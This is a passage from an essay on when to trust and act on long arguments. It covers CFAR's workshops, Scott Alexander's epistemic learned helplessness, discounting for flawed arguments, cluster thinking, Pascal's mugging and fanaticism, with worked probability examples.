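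Salamon listed many of the resulting confusions. Some people no longer know whether they may spend money or time on themselves when the future is at stake. Others go to the beach with friends because their to-do list tells them to avoid burnout, and can't work out how they used to enjoy their friends' company. She thought each confusion came from a fixable thinking error, and that people often get over the confusion. She compared these errors to the bucket errors of someone who learns that God is a poor explanation of the fossil record and concludes that his friends' lives have no meaning.

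In the same thread, Salamon gave a related rule of thumb, which is to look for an accompanying false belief if believing something would seriously impair your ability to do good things. This partly answers the reader who objected in 2010 that true beliefs can do harm. The rule works for the person who lost his faith and then his interest in his friends. But if a believer's community would shun him for giving up its observances, the harm would come from the shunning, and he may have no false belief to find.

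### Whether the teaching worked

One participant in the 2019 thread mentioned Salamon's essay on making explicit reasoning trustworthy and her later one on bucket errors, and asked how much more trustworthy CFAR's instructors had seen people's reasoning become.

There is little evidence that CFAR's teaching worked. For its 2015 longitudinal study, CFAR asked people the same questions before a workshop and about a year after it, and on average they reported improvements, including in well-being. But the study had no control group, and people who sign up for such a workshop may have improved without it. A staff member wrote in 2019 that the way CFAR attracted promising people had been necessary for nearly all of its impact, which makes it even harder to tell what the teaching added.

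An instructor compared CFAR's knowledge to a carpenter's, which comes from practice and from noticing what works. A critic replied that anyone can see whether a carpenter's tables and cabinets are good. CFAR had little to show that people could judge as easily.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, made a similar criticism at greater length. He worried that CFAR's staff were learning things that they could use in person but that nobody else could check or build on. He accepted that researchers may spend years on ideas they can't yet justify, but guessed that they should explain what they had found within about five years. Even so, he thought CFAR had done a surprising amount of good and should keep its funding.

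Salamon called this her favorite question in the thread and agreed that CFAR should do more to encourage explicit, checkable models. She said that part of CFAR's main aim was to help educate people who would go on to produce such knowledge, and that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit. She also described how CFAR now taught the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge. For example, Amy can ride a bicycle, and anyone can check that she can, but she can't explain how she keeps her balance. CFAR warned participants against dismissing hunches as worthless or treating them as established facts.

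This is close to Salamon's position in 2010, except that she wanted to use track records to decide between hunches and arguments. Another instructor wrote in a comment, drafted for the thread but posted only years later, that CFAR had no system for tracking its predictions or experiments.

Salamon did report that a summer program of two to three weeks, run for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), had produced some excellent researchers but also "most of our least stable people". She now thought that a four-day workshop often helped, but that too many weeks in workshops could harm people, because they need ordinary working days to find out whether their new ways of thinking work. CFAR planned to replace the program with shorter workshops, with time at home between them.

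## When a long argument should change what you do

Someone can practice all five of Salamon's habits and still find nothing wrong with an argument whose conclusion seems mad. Believing the argument, keeping it under consideration and acting on it are separate decisions. Suppose a colleague argues carefully that your bank will fail this year, and you can't see a flaw. You could believe him. You could stay unconvinced but read the bank's next accounts more closely than usual. Or you could move half your savings to another bank, which may make sense even if you think he is probably wrong, because moving money costs little.

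The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *The train to crazy town* (2026) that people reason more honestly when they feel free not to act on their conclusions. He found that his students rationalize most openly about charity and eating meat, because they feel they have to defend what they already do. A student who can say "I should probably give more, and I don't" has less reason to look for bad objections.

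### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander thought most people should go further and refuse even to be persuaded. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he described a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend said much of the point of CFAR was to find or create people with this skill. Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided this was a terrible idea.

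Alexander's first premise is that a skilled arguer can make a false claim convincing. He thought he could out-argue the average high school dropout on almost any topic, and that experts could do the same to him. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world, and it seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks. They were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but one traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, so they couldn't all be right.

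His second premise is that an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence if false arguments persuade you as often as true ones. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(it convinces you | its conclusion is true) / P(it convinces you | its conclusion is false)

If both probabilities are 90 percent, the fraction is 1 and your odds shouldn't change. If false arguments convince you only 30 percent of the time, the fraction is 3, and your probability for a claim you thought 10 percent likely should rise to 25 percent.

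The third premise is that most people can't tell good arguments from bad ones on most subjects. If any politician or smooth-talking boyfriend could argue someone into anything, she protects herself by rejecting whatever sounds weird. Alexander concluded that taking ideas seriously is a mistake "for 99% of people, 99% of the time", or at least that people should learn to do it last, after learning to judge which ideas are correct. He gave no data for the 99% figure.

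Salamon thinks people should listen to long arguments but discount them, while Alexander thinks most people should ignore them. But Alexander's experience with Velikovsky is a good example of her method. By reading several cranks, he learned how easily false history convinced him, so he stopped relying on his own judgment in that area but still trusted it on most other subjects. They therefore disagree mainly about how many people can learn where their judgment fails.

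Several readers were more hopeful than Alexander. One wrote that she used to fear charlatans but had learned to check weird claims by reading a few papers and asking experts. When she looked through an 1880 book of herbal medicine, she found in half a minute of searching that many of the treatments were poisonous. Another reader replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Alexander accepted that people can check simple questions, but said that cranks do best where studies conflict and readers have to decide which ones to trust.

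People who refuse to listen to arguments also miss some that are true and important. Alexander noted that in some circles, the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. One reader thought ordinary people already listen too little, and said he or she would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander replied that there would be many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who improved, though neither of them had any figures.

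History has examples for and against acting on convincing arguments. A law student who commented on the 2019 repost of the essay had studied American forced sterilization laws and found their supporters' arguments very convincing. When the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Justice Pierce Butler, whom the student thought wrong about everything else. Butler wrote no opinion, so nobody knows whether he had a better argument or simply refused to be moved. But people who trusted convention accepted slavery for centuries. Alexander conceded that someone has to stay open to strange arguments, since only such people can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

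### Allowing for a flaw nobody has found

People who do listen need to know how much to discount. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

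For example, suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a serious flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

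They recommended looking separately for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe not because it misunderstood gravity but because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first also helps.

Alexander had made a similar point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), where he explained that if an argument fails, you should fall back on what you would believe without it. Suppose a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, and you know nothing else about the race. If the model has a bug, you are back to about 50 percent, so your overall confidence should be well below the model's. But if Bob enters a fair-looking lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning starts at one in a billion. The lottery might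 be fixed, but you have no reason to think that someone fixed it for Bob, so that possibility doesn't raise your estimate of his chance.

One of Alexander's examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. Some LessWrong users put the chance at about 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for ages without harm. But physicists noticed that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They then used white dwarf stars to make a better argument that the collider was safe. Alexander concluded that if you are only 99 percent sure an argument is sound, it can reduce your estimate of a danger by a factor of about 100, but not 10²⁰.

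The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose Nina reads a detailed argument that the council is 99 percent likely to approve a railway station next to a plot of land. She thinks the argument is 70 percent likely to be sound, and that approval is 10 percent likely if it isn't. The probability of approval is then:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.693 + 0.030 = 0.723, or about 72 percent

If she buys the plot, she gains $10,000 if the council approves the station and loses $50,000 if it doesn't. At 99 percent, her expected gain is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 50,000 = $9,400. At 72.3 percent, it is 7,230 − 13,850, a loss of about $6,600. She shouldn't buy, even though she has found no flaw in the argument and thinks it is probably right. To justify buying, she would need to be at least 82 percent sure that the argument was sound.

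If Nina can arrange the deal so that she loses only $5,000 when the council says no, her expected gain is about $5,800, and she should go ahead. This is another reason to build safeguards into plans, as Salamon advises, because a smaller possible loss lets people act on arguments they only half trust. The 70 percent is still a guess, though Nina could improve it by checking how often similar arguments have proved correct.

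### Stakes that outweigh any discount

A large enough gain can outweigh the discount. If the land would gain $20,000 instead of $10,000, Nina should buy it even with the $50,000 loss, though only just. That seems reasonable for land. But suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a quadrillion happy days. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more days. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

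Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting how much an uncertain argument can count, however much is at stake. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for error. In his example, Karnofsky halved the vaccine charity's estimate twice and cut the space charity's successively by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's.

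A cluster thinker considers the choice from several perspectives and weights each by how reliable it seems. The calculation favors the space charity but gets little weight because it is so uncertain. The vaccine charity seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities like it have a better track record, so the cluster thinker gives to it. On this approach, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

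Karnofsky's main reason was that one bad number can ruin a long calculation. He also noted that successful forecasting systems combine several models without letting any one dominate. If one part of such a system differs from the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a coding error.

Karnofsky admitted that cluster thinking can look strange, since it may count one charity's better management as heavily as a claim that another charity's goal matters 200 billion times more. If that claim is true, cluster thinking gives up an enormous amount of good. But he meant it only for decisions. He thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas, and that the world probably had too little of it. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should make the argument more certain, because promising a larger benefit won't help.

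### The train to crazy town

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Karnofsky at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared the problem to a train ride. A passenger might start by agreeing that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbor's. A few stops later, he hears that the future could contain so many people that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than anything he could do for people alive today. Cotra said that some people get off before this stop, others stay on, and there may be more stops after it.

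*when to get off the train to crazy town*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that people can also come back from an extreme conclusion, as a commenter named Saulius had. He had decided that the best possible future was one in which AI fills the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss, and that he should devote his life to making this more likely. But he did nothing about it, and when he asked himself why, he realized that the prospect made him sad. Utilitarianism had matched his values in ordinary cases, and he had mistaken it for those values. Salamon recommended this check in her fifth habit, and it worked before he had done anything drastic.

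Peter McLaughlin argued that there can't be a rule for when to stop following an argument. People might follow a principle until it gets too crazy, or until it conflicts with another principle. But any higher principle for choosing between these rules could also lead to crazy conclusions. If he is right, people have to use judgment, and they can't fully justify where they stop.

Chappell suggested that people don't need to choose a single point at which to stop following an argument. A donor could give $700 to malaria prevention, $200 to animal welfare and $100 to protecting the distant future, roughly in proportion to how credible she finds the case for each. If the case for one is badly wrong, she wastes only the money she gave to it. He admitted that the proportions are somewhat arbitrary. He added a stricter rule that people should distrust any calculation in favor of violence, theft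 or other serious violations of ordinary morality. Such calculations are usually wrong, and the person making one can't tell whether his is an exception. This rule is easier to defend than a general suspicion of strange conclusions, because it still lets people give money to strange causes.

### Following expected value all the way

Some philosophers would follow an argument even to a conclusion that seems absurd. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagined a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research that has a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value, however small the chance. He used "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a modest good for certain. Wilkinson agreed that this is counterintuitive, but he thought the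 alternatives were worse and that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cited, jurors shown mock evidence were as likely to convict when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

One argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. A 99 percent chance of saving a million people seems better than saving one person for certain, and a 98 percent chance of saving a trillion seems better still. If every such step is an improvement, a tiny chance of saving enough people must be better than saving one for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny that some step is an improvement, however many more lives it offers.

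Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* describes a problem for a donor who prefers a 3 percent chance that 1,000 people live to a 2 percent chance that a billion do. Suppose there are 100 equally likely histories of the world. In the first two, a good harvest saved 1,000 people in ancient Egypt. The donor can save nearly a billion people in those same two histories, or 1,000 people in the third. Trying to save the billion is clearly better, since it is more likely to work and would save more people. But if she counts the Egyptians as well, she faces her original choice, and prefers the option that saves fewer people. So her decision depends on whether she counts a harvest thousands of years ago that she can't affect.

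She could reply that only the difference she makes should count. Wilkinson's answer was that an impartial judgment has to compare whole worlds. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a game pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on forever. A ticket to play if a coin lands heads is as good as a ticket to play if it lands tails. Now suppose you already hold a heads ticket. A second heads ticket would double your prize if the coin lands heads, while a tails ticket would guarantee you one game. Both combinations give you the same chances of winning 4, 8 and every larger prize, but in the remaining half of cases two heads tickets pay nothing, while one of each pays 2. The tails ticket is therefore the better one to add, even though the two tickets are equally good without that background.

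Wilkinson replied that a more careful version of the Egyptian argument still works. Even so, Russell's result weakens the complaint that only people who reject fanaticism let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Neither side can keep every principle that seems obvious, so it is reasonable not to rely on expected value alone.

### When people acted, and when they didn't

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would accept a gamble with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Each time the gamble is taken, the expected value rises by 2 percent. After ten gambles, the expected value is about 22 percent higher, but the world has about one chance in 840 of still existing. A jury later convicted him of fraud over his customers' money. People with no theory about maximizing expected value also gamble with other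 people's deposits, so the case is better evidence that he didn't limit his losses than that his philosophy made him a criminal.

Group pressure may explain more of the harm from extreme ideologies than reasoning does. A reader of *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* suggested that people who invent an extreme ideology probably reason more explicitly than those who join it. If so, discounting arguments might have helped the founders, but friends outside the group and a way to leave would have helped their followers more.

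Too much caution about acting on arguments can also be deadly. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) used the case to argue that people often have to act on rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also argued that Pascal's mugging is a poor objection to worrying about AI, since the people who worry don't think the probability of disaster is tiny.

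In 2010, a reader had some grounds to suspect that the Singularity Institute's concern with an intelligence explosion came from nutty reasoning, since the argument was long and little of it could be tested. Even good evidence that AI can speed up AI research wouldn't establish that the process will keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability, or that the result will be a disaster. The reader still had to hear the argument to know what evidence to watch for, but emptying his savings over it that year would have meant acting on steps that nobody had yet been able to check.
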